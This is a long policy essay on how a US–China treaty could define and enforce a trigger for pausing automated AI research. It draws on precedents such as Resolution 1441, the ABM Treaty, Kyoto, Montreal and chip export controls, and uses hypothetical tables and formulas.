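Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which the Security Council adopted unanimously in November 2002, used vague terms in the trigger itself. Any further failure by Iraq to disarm and cooperate would be a "material breach". If inspectors reported one, the Council would meet at once to "consider the situation", and Iraq would face "serious consequences". The text did not specify whether other states could then use force. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they claimed that the resolution authorised them to do so, but France and Russia denied this.

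Part of the dispute was about the verb "consider". The British government argued that if the Council had meant to keep the decision for itself, the resolution would have required it to "decide" what to do, not just "consider" the situation. Opponents replied that the resolution lacked the phrase the Council traditionally uses to authorise force, "all necessary means". No court had jurisdiction to settle the question. Byers finds both arguments plausible and thinks the Council's members knew this when they voted. A few weeks before the war, the French ambassador reportedly advised Washington to rely on its own reading, because a failed attempt to get a clearer resolution would remove any doubt that the war was illegal.

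Byers defends the wording as a way to limit damage. President George W. Bush was set on removing Saddam Hussein, so a clear refusal might have led him to justify the war by claiming a broad right to strike first, which could have done lasting harm to the rules on the use of force. Byers calls intentional ambiguity "a legal safety valve" that buys time.

That is not very reassuring for a research trigger. The dispute over the resolution's meaning peaked when an invasion was imminent, and the strongest state acted on its own reading. Byers himself observes that the more ambiguous a rule is, the more power and influence can affect how it is applied. The Council worded its May 2003 resolution on Iraq very tightly, leaving little room to claim that it retroactively approved the war.

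An unclear text can also favour one side in later talks. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property lets members exclude plants from patents but requires them to protect plant varieties by patents or another effective system. Members promised to review the provision after four years, and Byers expects the review to favour protection because the whole agreement is about strengthening intellectual property. A state that could not get the AI trigger it wanted might therefore concentrate on the treaty's preamble. A preamble about preventing loss of control would support reading "most AI research" in a way that sets off the trigger earlier, while one about protecting innovation would support a reading that sets it off later.

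McLaughlin and Schmitt (2017), in *The need for clarity in international cyber law*, argue that legal ambiguity may tempt some states in the short term but is a poor strategic choice. Their example also shows that seeking clarity can prevent agreement, since the UN talks on cyber operations that they discuss had just ended without consensus.

### Occupied territory, Taiwan and missile defence

The Security Council adopted Resolution 242 after the Six-Day War of 1967, in which Israel captured land from its neighbours. The French text calls for Israel to withdraw from "the occupied territories". The English text says only "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", which arguably does not mean all of them. Byers quotes the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, who wrote that some delegates would accept only the French version and others only the English one. Israel pressed hard for the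 difference, which limited its diplomatic defeat.

Without the two versions there would probably have been no resolution. The ambiguity kept the subject open for negotiation, and the resolution then served as the agreed basis for the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel. But it was their 1979 peace treaty, a precise text with a map and a timetable, that produced Israel's withdrawal from the Sinai. No comparable text followed for the Golan Heights, which Israel still holds.

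In the Shanghai Communiqué of February 1972, the United States and China set out many of their disagreements in separate paragraphs. On Taiwan, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the strait considered the island part of China, and said it did not challenge that position. Because it acknowledged this view without endorsing it, Washington could improve relations with Beijing while keeping its defence treaty with Taiwan. The blog post *dis advantages of dis ambiguity* (2020) argues that the rapprochement would have been impossible if Washington had insisted on a firm guarantee to Taiwan.

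The communiqué also contained a qualitative trigger. The United States would gradually withdraw its forces from Taiwan "as the tension in the area diminishes". The text named no measure of tension and nobody to assess it, which in practice left the decision to Washington. The last American troops left in 1979, after the United States had recognised the government in Beijing. By then Washington wanted China's help against the Soviet Union, so it had its own reasons to keep the promise.

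A vague promise worked less well when those reasons were weaker. In its August 1982 communiqué with China, the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually but gave no end date. Ten years later President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan and maintained that American policy had not changed. According to the security website War on the Rocks, Washington values this freedom because a binding commitment would make it harder to deter China from attacking Taiwan without encouraging Taiwan to declare independence.

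The ABM Treaty differs because one government found a second reading of it 13 years after signing. The treaty banned both sides from developing, testing or deploying missile defences based in space. It defined a missile defence by its purpose, stopping strategic missiles, and described it as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. An agreed statement required the parties to discuss specific limits on systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers, if these appeared in the future.

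American officials had told Congress that the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned developing and testing space-based lasers. But Ronald Reagan wanted a missile defence that might use them, and in October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty allowed such tests. The dispute turned on the treaty's definition of a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, read "currently" as limiting the ban to the technology of 1972. He argued that the treaty's agreed statement on future technologies would have been unnecessary if the ban already covered lasers. On the older reading, "currently" meant that the list only gave examples, so the ban also covered new inventions.

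The Soviet Union rejected the new reading, as did Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators. Within about a week, Secretary of State George Shultz said the administration considered the new reading justified but would keep its programme within the old one. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and concluded that it did not support Sofaer. Congress then restricted spending to tests that fitted the older reading, which was largely why the treaty continued to bind the United States. The Clinton administration formally returned to that reading in 1993.

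Mikhail Troitskiy, a Moscow political analyst quoted in RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018), thinks ambiguity helps when all sides consent to it. The diplomats who accepted Resolution 242 and the Shanghai Communiqué knew that others would read the words differently. The Soviet government had not agreed to an ambiguous treaty, so the American announcement looked like a broken promise.

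### Three phrases about AI

Scientists and governments have already written several qualitative phrases about AI. None is a treaty trigger, but the table shows how each would work in one.

| Wording | Who would decide | On what evidence | What a state would lose by denying the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists' red line on self-improvement, March 2024 | National regulators, with an international audit of their rules | Tests, numerical guarantees or proofs from developers | Access to foreign markets |
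| "Super intelligence", September 2026 | Each government, by its own definition | None specified | Nothing specified |
| "Major military actions", November 2026 | Each government, for its own forces | None specified, and mostly secret | Nothing specified, though its rival might stop complying |

The red line comes from a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a conference series for Chinese and Western scientists. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) lists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton among the attendees. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI "should be able to" copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The line also covers building new systems of similar or greater ability, so a laboratory could not avoid it by arguing that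 its model had improved only its successor.

The words "should be able to" are ambiguous. A laboratory could say its system is unable to improve itself because the software blocks any training run a manager has not approved. A regulator could reply that the system has the skill and could use it if the block failed.

"Assistance" is vague. When Claude leads a task at Anthropic, a person makes a general request and supervises, which probably counts as both approval and assistance. On that reading, the company would cross the line only when AI worked without human involvement, which is the top level of the company's scale. It could go far beyond a 50 per cent threshold before then. Chinese official wording can leave similar gaps. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes a statement that mankind should be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", which does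 not specify who would press it or which moments are critical.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers and wanted tests ready before there was a meaningful risk of anyone crossing the lines. Under IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would make their case to domestic authorities, and an international body would set verification standards. An American or Chinese regulator would still judge its own country's companies, and excluding either country from world markets would hurt everyone who trades with it.

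"Super intelligence" would be a much worse trigger. In AI research the term means a hypothetical system that surpasses people in every field, and Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that Trump took over an existing term. But Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that his executive order of 29 September gives it the meaning "artificial intelligence" already has in American law. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would include a spam filter. If a treaty bound a state once it had built super intelligence, both countries would have crossed the threshold years ago under the order's definition, but neither would have crossed it under the researchers' definition. A bill in Congress adds to the confusion, since Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*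 (2026) describes it as aimed at one type of AI.

The American meaning may also change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, reports that the president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition. No public text is known. The definition is supposed to reflect the "continuously advancing technological frontier", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump mandates 'super intelligence' replace 'AI' in US government*. If the definition changed as the technology advanced, a treaty threshold based on it would change too, and the United States could redefine a treaty obligation by amending its own law.

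China has avoided this problem by not adopting the word. Its foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording (The Straits Times, *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*) but kept using its own. So far the ambiguity has harmed neither side, because the term only names a dialogue.

*Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) quotes an interview in which Bessent described the November understanding on military AI in three ways. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. If an officer approved the launch of 200 drones, which then chose their own targets for six hours, the attack would break the first version because the drones would make decisions without human involvement.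 It would satisfy the third because a human approved the launch. Whether it satisfied the second would depend on whether the attack counted as major and whether approving the launch was enough to make the drones non-autonomous. A rival would see the explosions but not whether a person or the AI had chosen the targets.

### When a vague trigger would still bind

A state that has crossed a vague threshold can weigh what it gains by denying the fact against what it loses if the denial fails. Let G be the value of continuing its research, s the chance that the denial succeeds, and L the loss if it fails. Denial pays if s × G is greater than (1 − s) × L, so to deter it the loss has to be at least

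L = s × G / (1 − s)

| Chance that denial succeeds | Loss needed if continuing is worth 10 | Loss needed if continuing is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 |
| 80% | 40 | 4 |

Unclear wording makes a denial more likely to succeed, and the loss needed to deter denial rises faster than that likelihood. Negotiators therefore have to make denial less believable, increase the loss it brings, or ask for less when the trigger fires.

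Worked examples would make denial less believable. The parties could describe ten imaginary laboratories in an annex and specify which ones meet the trigger, leaving only the cases in between open to argument. They could also publish an agreed negotiating record, so that neither could later rely on a secret one as Sofaer did. Regular declarations would also help, because a state would have to commit to facts before it knew which interpretation of the trigger it would need.

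A vague term also works better if someone has the authority to apply it. In the United States, "frontier model" is loosely defined, but under an executive order of June 2026 the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that the agency will use a secret benchmark, which is hard to design around, and that companies can ask in advance how it is likely to classify a model. Companies can accept this because they all answer to one government. Two rival governments would need a panel that neither controls, or a rule that puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to continue. Under that rule, unclear evidence would lead to a pause, so a state that had not crossed the threshold would sometimes have to stop.

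The easiest change may be to make the trigger require less. If it required only a month's pause, continuing research might be worth 1 to the state instead of 10, and a tenth of the penalty would be enough. Resolution 1441 did get the Security Council to meet, although its members could not agree on what to do next. A treaty could use "most AI research" to trigger an emergency meeting and the release of laboratory records, and reserve a full halt for an exact threshold. If the parties did not agree on that threshold by a fixed date, a default number could apply, though whichever state preferred the default would then have a reason to stall.

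Critics of vague terms could object that governments choose them because they cannot agree on who decides, on what evidence and with what penalty, so requiring agreement on these points defeats the purpose. A defender could answer that precise treaties need the same agreement. The INF Treaty's range limit was exact, and the parties still could not settle whether a missile broke it. Two governments may also find it easier to agree on a panel whose rulings they cannot predict than on a number whose effect on them they can calculate. The defender's argument seems stronger, as long as the panel really is hard to predict.

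American and Chinese officials would object to vague terms for different reasons. American officials could argue that such terms bind a democracy more tightly than its rival. Congress and former negotiators held Reagan to the older reading of the ABM Treaty, while no Soviet legislature stopped the radar at Krasnoyarsk. Chinese officials could reply that the United States has reinterpreted a missile treaty, gone to war on its own reading of a resolution, and renamed a technology by presidential order, so an unclear term would end up meaning whatever Washington needed. A treaty could partly answer the American objection by providing evidence from inside Chinese laboratories, and it could help answer the Chinese one by creating a panel that Washington could not overrule. Beijing would have to open its laboratories, and Washington would have to accept rulings that went against it.

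## Climate and ozone treaties that set unequal obligations

If two governments cannot agree on a shared trigger, they could write a different one for each country. Environmental treaties have openly set unequal obligations since the 1980s. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let poorer countries start ten years later. The climate agreements of the 1990s put countries on fixed lists and limited only the richer group's emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target.

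### A list without China

The 1992 climate convention rests on a principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which developed countries should take the lead (United Nations, 1992). Its Annex I listed the rich economies of the time, along with Russia and Eastern Europe. The remaining countries, including China, had only general duties. The preamble in UNFCCC's *Full Text of the Convention* justifies this division on the grounds that developed countries had produced most past and current emissions. It also predicts that developing countries' share would grow, but no clause moved a country onto the list once its share had grown.

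The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 capped each listed country's average yearly emissions from 2008 to 2012 at a fixed percentage of its 1990 emissions. According to the Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), the percentage was 93 for the United States, 92 for most of Western Europe and 108 for Australia. China had no cap, and the parties could not give it one without its written consent. Even countries that wanted to change their status found it hard. In *The road less travelled*, Depledge (2009) attributed the mixed results of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Turkey, which all tried to move between lists, to onerous procedures, contentious politics and worries about weakening the limits.

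Five months before Kyoto, the US Senate passed a resolution usually called Byrd–Hagel, after its two main sponsors. It opposed any agreement that limited Annex I countries unless the agreement also set specific limits for developing countries "within the same compliance period". The U.S. Senate's *S. Res. 98* (1997) names China among the exempt countries and warns of job losses and "trade disadvantages". It also opposes any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, whatever other countries do. The vote was 95 to 0, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 105th Congress* (1997).

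The resolution was not binding, but a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. The Clinton administration said it would not submit the Kyoto Protocol until developing countries also made commitments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change Treaty*. The United States never ratified it. American negotiators had looked for a compromise, and the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 105-54* lists "graduation requirements for developing countries" among their proposals. Such requirements would presumably have added a country to the group with emissions limits once it became rich enough or emitted enough, but the protocol did not include them.

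### Emissions inside and outside the limits

The table gives yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry, in millions of tonnes. The figures come from the *2025 report* (2025) of EDGAR, a European Commission database.

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2005 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2,414 | 3,648 | 6,236 | 10,750 | 13,125 |
| United States | 4,984 | 5,929 | 5,888 | 5,133 | 4,632 |
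| 27 current EU members | 3,806 | 3,560 | 3,686 | 3,082 | 2,462 |

China had overtaken the United States by 2005, three years before Kyoto's limits began to apply. The Kyoto percentage, applied to these figures, would have required American emissions about 1,250 million tonnes below their 2005 level. China's yearly emissions had risen by twice that amount in the previous five years. The United States did reach 93 per cent of its 1990 level in 2024, without the treaty. (The comparison is rough, because Kyoto also covered other gases and some changes in forests.)

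The senators were therefore right that a treaty without limits on China would miss much of the problem. But the figures don't show that the exemption caused China's growth. That growth came from building factories, power stations and cities, and might have continued under a treaty with a generous Chinese limit. The figures also can't show how much a leader loses by accepting limits alone, because the United States never accepted them.

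Kyoto also set Russia a limit that required no cuts. The limit was 100 per cent of Russia's 1990 emissions, but the country's economy had shrunk after the Soviet collapse, and in 2000 its emissions were 31 per cent below their 1990 level. This left Russia with spare allowances it could sell. An AI trigger based on an old measurement could likewise require nothing of a state whose position had changed since.

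### Ten more years, with a cap and a fund

Under the Montreal Protocol, a developing country could delay its obligations by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the main controlled substances, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. The country also had to stay below that limit during the delay, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 5*. Developed countries later brought their deadline for ending CFC use forward to 1996, while developing countries kept theirs of 2010, so the gap grew to 14 years.

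The cap was loose for a populous country. With 1.1 billion people, China could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, nearly a third of world consumption in the mid-1980s. Consumption on that scale would have undone much of the treaty's benefit. The fixed end date and the promise of money probably did more than the cap to prevent it.

In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol met in London and agreed on a fund to help developing countries stop using ozone-depleting substances. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. Article 5 ties developing countries' obligations to this help. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not begin non-compliance procedures against it until they have met to decide what to do. Developed countries that failed to pay would therefore be less able to complain.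 The climate convention also makes developing countries' efforts depend on finance, but those countries had no limits on their emissions, so developed countries did not get emission limits in return for their payments.

The Montreal Protocol kept unequal obligations when it added limits on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced many of the older chemicals and turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The general limits began in 2019, according to the treaty text published by the UK government (2024). Most developing countries started in 2024, and a smaller group may wait until 2028. The smaller group must eventually cut to 15 per cent of its baseline, compared with 20 per cent for the 2024 group. However, the smaller group's baseline covers later years and may be higher.

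The clearest evidence that countries have complied with the Montreal Protocol comes from the atmosphere. The encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 in much of the world and 2066 over Antarctica, which would be impossible if many countries were cheating on a large scale. Some cheating did occur. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery and a Chinese crackdown. Scientists used air samples to detect a violation that did not appear in official declarations, and no equivalent test exists for automated research.

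### Targets that each country sets

The Paris Agreement does not list the countries that carry heavier obligations. Every country must submit a target every five years, and each new target is supposed to go further than the last. Developed countries "should continue taking the lead", in the wording of the Centre for International Law's *2015 Paris Agreement* (2015). The duty is to submit a target and pursue measures towards it, so a country can miss its target without breaking the agreement.

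Nearly every state joined on these terms. Between 2015 and 2024, China's emissions rose by 22 per cent, while American emissions fell by 10 per cent. Researchers expect China's emissions to fall by 0.9 per cent in 2026 and American emissions by 1.3 per cent, according to Europa Press' *Las emisiones de CO2 de combustibles fósiles caerán un 0,4% en 2026* (2026). They attribute part of the expected worldwide fall to the conflict in Iran, which reduced oil consumption. It is hard to tell how much the Paris Agreement contributed to any of these changes.

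The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, both times under Trump, even though it chose its own target. So the list cannot have been the only reason for American opposition to climate treaties.

### Why one difference lasted

Senators had accepted unequal obligations before Kyoto. In 1988 the Senate approved the Montreal Protocol by 83 votes to none, although the protocol's ten-year delay for some countries would have failed the Byrd–Hagel test of "the same compliance period". Senators accepted the delay partly because it was based on a quantity. A country qualified because it used few ozone-depleting chemicals, and that reason would no longer apply if its use grew. Kyoto's list was based on which countries were rich in 1992. As China grew, its exemption looked less fair to Americans, but the protocol had no provision for adjusting to that growth.

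A Montreal-style test might have prevented some of this resentment. Suppose Kyoto had exempted developing countries only while they emitted less than 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person. China emitted about 2.1 tonnes per person in 1990 and 4.8 in 2005, so it would have crossed the threshold in about 2006. Chinese negotiators would have foreseen this and might have refused to sign, or asked for 10 tonnes. But they would have been arguing about one number before China reached the threshold, and applying it afterwards would not have required China's consent.

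Payment mattered because it gave both sides something to lose. Developing countries accepted a deadline in return for help from developed countries.

The best counterargument is that Montreal succeeded because it was cheap. A few companies made most CFCs, and they found substitutes they could sell. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. Cutting carbon dioxide meant changing how whole economies produced energy, and even a well-designed test might not have persuaded U.S. senators to accept that cost. The difference in cost seems at least as important as the design, and it matters for AI because automated research has no obvious substitute and halting it would probably be expensive. The design still determined whether a growing country had to start sharing the cost.

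### Unequal triggers for AI research

Astria and Borea can illustrate the effects these designs would have. Astria is at 40 per cent automation, rising by 10 points a year, and Borea is at 20 per cent, rising by 20 points a year.

| Rule | Astria stops | Borea stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list that names only Astria, with a 50% threshold | After 12 months, at 50% | Never | Borea leads from month 18 |
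| Separate thresholds of 50% for Astria and 45% for Borea | After 12 months, at 50% | After 15 months, at 45% | Astria leads by 5 points |
| Borea stops a year after Astria, with no cap | After 12 months, at 50% | After 24 months, at 60% | Borea leads by 10 points |
| Rising duties for both: growth of at most 5 points a year from 40%, and a halt at 50% | After 24 months, at 50% | After 36 months, at 50% | Astria leads until month 36, then they are level |

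A list that named only the United States would repeat Kyoto's mistake of exempting a country that was catching up. China took more than a decade to overtake the United States in emissions, but Borea needs only 18 months to overtake it in AI.

Separate thresholds are easy to write, but each government would ask why the other's number was different. Kyoto's percentages came from bargaining, and the protocol gave no formula for them. A formula would let the parties update the thresholds without reopening the whole dispute. Montreal's measure, consumption per person, made sense for refrigerators but would not work here, because the danger from automated research depends on the most advanced laboratory, not on the country's population. A limit on research compute per person would also let China use about four times as much as the United States, which Washington would never accept.

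A later start would need a baseline, which states could manipulate. The Montreal Protocol based developing countries' CFC limits on their average consumption from 1995 to 1997, so a country that used more in those years could get a higher limit, up to the cap. If Borea's permanent ceiling were its average share of automated research during the delay, Borea would have a reason to automate as fast as possible.

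Duties that rise in steps avoid the need to label either state. The same steps apply to both, and Borea reaches them later only because it is behind. The first step could be a declaration, the next inspections, and then a limit on growth before the final halt. The steps would have to be quick to apply, because if they were 10 points apart, a company moving at Anthropic's recent pace of about 25 points in six months would reach a new one about every ten weeks.

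### Whether a delay lets the rival overtake

Critics can fairly object that ozone was never a contest for security. A country that used CFCs for an extra decade got cheaper refrigerators for a while but no military advantage, and foreign companies sold it the substitutes afterwards. The Senate feared "trade disadvantages" in 1997, but losing jobs to a rival is much less serious than losing a military lead. If automated research produced a sudden jump in power, the state that had stopped first might never recover.

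The objection depends on the length of the delay and the speed of the laggard. When Astria stops, Borea is 10 points behind and gaining 20 points a year, so it draws level after

safe delay = gap / speed = 10 / 20 = half a year

If Borea has hidden 5 points of progress, the safe delay falls to three months. It would be shorter still if Borea's research sped up as AI took over more of it. If China is only four to seven months behind, even a half-year delay could be too long. The objection therefore rules out a delay anywhere near Montreal's ten years.

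A delay with a cap, such as the 45 per cent ceiling for Borea, is still possible because the cap would prevent overtaking. But the cap protects Astria only if inspectors can check it, since Astria could lose its lead if Borea exceeded the cap for a year. Under the Montreal Protocol, exceeding the cap for a year did little harm, and other countries could respond at their next meeting.

The payment clause would need the same caution. If Borea could suspend its duties by complaining that promised help had not arrived, and the parties met once a year to consider complaints, Borea could gain 20 points before the next meeting. Astria would want Borea to remain bound during a dispute, while Borea would want the help in advance. An independent account could hold the money and release it as inspectors confirmed each step, but if the help were technology, it would be harder to withhold or recover.

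A state that wants its obligations to start later also has to claim that it is behind. China has long described itself as a developing country in climate talks, where the status brings benefits. In AI, Chinese state media prefer to report how small the gap has become, and a gap of 3 per cent would hardly justify a delay. Chinese negotiators could instead ask for a one-year delay by quoting Trump, who said in September that the United States was at least a year ahead.

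## Trading chip export controls against trigger definitions

Money helped developing countries accept the ozone rules, but China would probably want something else in return for accepting a research automation trigger. It has long asked the United States to loosen its export controls on advanced chips. Trading a concession on one issue for a concession on another is called issue linkage, and the two governments already use it in trade. At Busan in October 2025, they agreed to pause their escalating tariffs and export controls together.

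### When linkage makes a deal possible

The values in the table are invented. Astria wants a strict trigger that Borea dislikes, and Borea wants chips that Astria would rather not sell.

| Agreement | Value to Astria | Value to Borea |
|---|---|---|
| Strict trigger only | 6 | −4 |
| Chip sales only | −3 | 7 |
| Both together | 3 | 3 |

Each agreement on its own would leave one of the states worse off, so that state would refuse it. Both gain from the package because each values what it receives more than what it gives up. If Borea's own chip industry improved until foreign chips were worth only 3 to Borea, the package would leave Borea 1 worse off and it would refuse.

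Linkage can also block a deal that would have succeeded on its own. Suppose a channel for reporting AI incidents is worth 1 to each state, but Borea won't sign unless it also gets the chips. That package would leave Astria worse off by 2 overall, so neither state gets the channel.

### How chip sales would move the crossing dates

Chips and triggers are also connected in substance. More chips would let Chinese developers increase their training runs faster, so China would reach a compute trigger sooner. When two states' compute grows at different rates, the delay between their crossings is

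delay in years = ln(T/C₂)/ln(g₂) − ln(T/C₁)/ln(g₁)

where T is the threshold, C₁ and C₂ are the largest training runs of the leader and the follower, and g₁ and g₂ are their yearly growth factors.

This example uses hypothetical figures. The largest American run uses 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that amount quadruples each year. The largest Chinese run uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which triples each year under tight export controls and grows fivefold under loose ones.

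| Threshold | United States crosses after | China crosses after, tight controls | China crosses after, loose controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 13.9 months | 32.7 months | 22.3 months |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 33.9 months | 57.9 months | 39.5 months |

At the lower threshold, looser chip export controls cut the time that the United States is bound alone from 18.8 months to 8.4. Raising the threshold to 10²⁸ lengthens that period to 24 months under tight controls, because China is growing more slowly than the United States, but shortens it to 5.6 months under loose controls.

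American negotiators shouldn't count the earlier Chinese date as a gain in itself. Under separate activation, the treaty would bind China on the day it catches up with the halted United States, so selling chips would bring both events forward by 10 months. Under joint activation, both countries stop after 13.9 months, when China's largest run would be at 18 per cent of the threshold with tight controls and 32 per cent with loose ones. Selling chips would shrink the American lead under either rule, so the United States would need something else in return, such as Chinese consent to a trigger based on automated research or to inspections that China would otherwise refuse.

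### Chip controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, loosened them slightly in January 2026. Its default had been to refuse licences to sell advanced chips to China, but it said it would now consider chips below a set performance level, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case (BIS, 2026). The administration took 25 per cent of the revenue from H200 sales, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, so it has already been willing to trade chip access for something else.

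Chinese companies bought few H200s. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reported that Beijing first resisted the sales, then let a few companies buy limited quantities while it promoted Chinese chips. It also cites the research firm TrendForce's projection that foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market would fall from 34 per cent in 2025 to 21 per cent in 2026. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026).

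Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind (AsiaOne). If Beijing limits purchases of H200s, which it is already allowed to buy, offering more of them would gain the United States little in return. Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips, would be a stronger offer. A former OpenAI researcher claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China (Business Standard, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

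Chinese developers have also rented American chips in other countries, and BIS restricted this on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to Chinese companies. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that linked sites count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting its capacity. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS will review applications case by case, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

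The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. They could still run research agents or test new training methods, so the limit constrains large training runs much more than automated research.

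The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. Suppose China lost that quarter and its largest training run shrank in proportion. If its compute tripled each year, it would reach any given compute threshold about three months later than it otherwise would. A one-time cut in supply would therefore matter less than the lasting change in growth rates in the earlier example.

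During the Shenzhen summit, Trump told Fox News that the United States could let China buy Blackwells "in two years or three years", because Nvidia would have something better by then (The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*). He asked for nothing in return. If Beijing believes it will get the chips anyway, it has less reason to accept a trigger in exchange. But Trump's term ends in January 2029, so most of the period he mentioned falls under his successor. By early December he was saying that China should not get Nvidia's technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026).

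Congress may take some of this choice away from the president. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of the machines that make chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Overwatch bill would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, which could make the rules harder to loosen.

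These bills would weaken an American offer, because a president could promise chips that Congress then refused to release. But if Congress did approve a trade, the Chinese government could rely on it more than on a president's promise alone.

China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, called the November rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way" (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). In September, The Korea Times had quoted Paul Triolo as saying that Chinese officials would treat new controls as a breach of the Busan agreement and retaliate by restricting rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons.

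Beijing can also use rare earths to bargain for chips, or to punish Washington for withholding them. China could offer secure supplies of these metals without letting anyone inspect its laboratories. It could also offer to buy more American farm products. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, quotes the consultant George Chen, who considered farm trade easier to advance than AI and chip controls. Washington would have to value a trigger more than these simpler concessions.

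### Whether to discuss chips and AI safety together

According to The Korea Times, former Biden officials have said that Chinese officials at the Geneva talks in May 2024 tied progress on AI safety to the removal of American chip controls. Six months later, Xi agreed with Biden on human control of nuclear weapons while the chip controls were still in force, so China did not make their removal a condition for every agreement on AI.

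By September 2026, Chinese officials had stopped making the demand in talks on AI. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, attended the New York session that led to the incident channel and said nobody there raised export controls. He also said the United States had taken all national security controls "off the table" in that week's trade talks. In Shenzhen, neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout mentioned chips, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

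Elsewhere, Beijing still objects to the controls. After the September summit, the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should not "adopt a defensive posture towards each other" in AI. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks China has become more confident that it can make its own chips. Triolo suggests another reason for the silence, that neither government can let people at home see it making concessions. If he is right, the two sides could be willing to trade in private but unable to announce it.

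American officials see the controls as protecting their country's lead. In its January rule, BIS justified even the sale of older chips by the need to keep American "technological superiority". Supporters of tighter controls cite testimony that the restrictions have slowed China's progress in making AI chips. On this view, trading chips for a trigger would mean giving up the advantage to regulate it. Opponents reply that keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rival Huawei a protected market in which to improve. If the opponents are right, the United States would give up less by selling chips than its officials assume, which would make a deal linking chips to a trigger easier.

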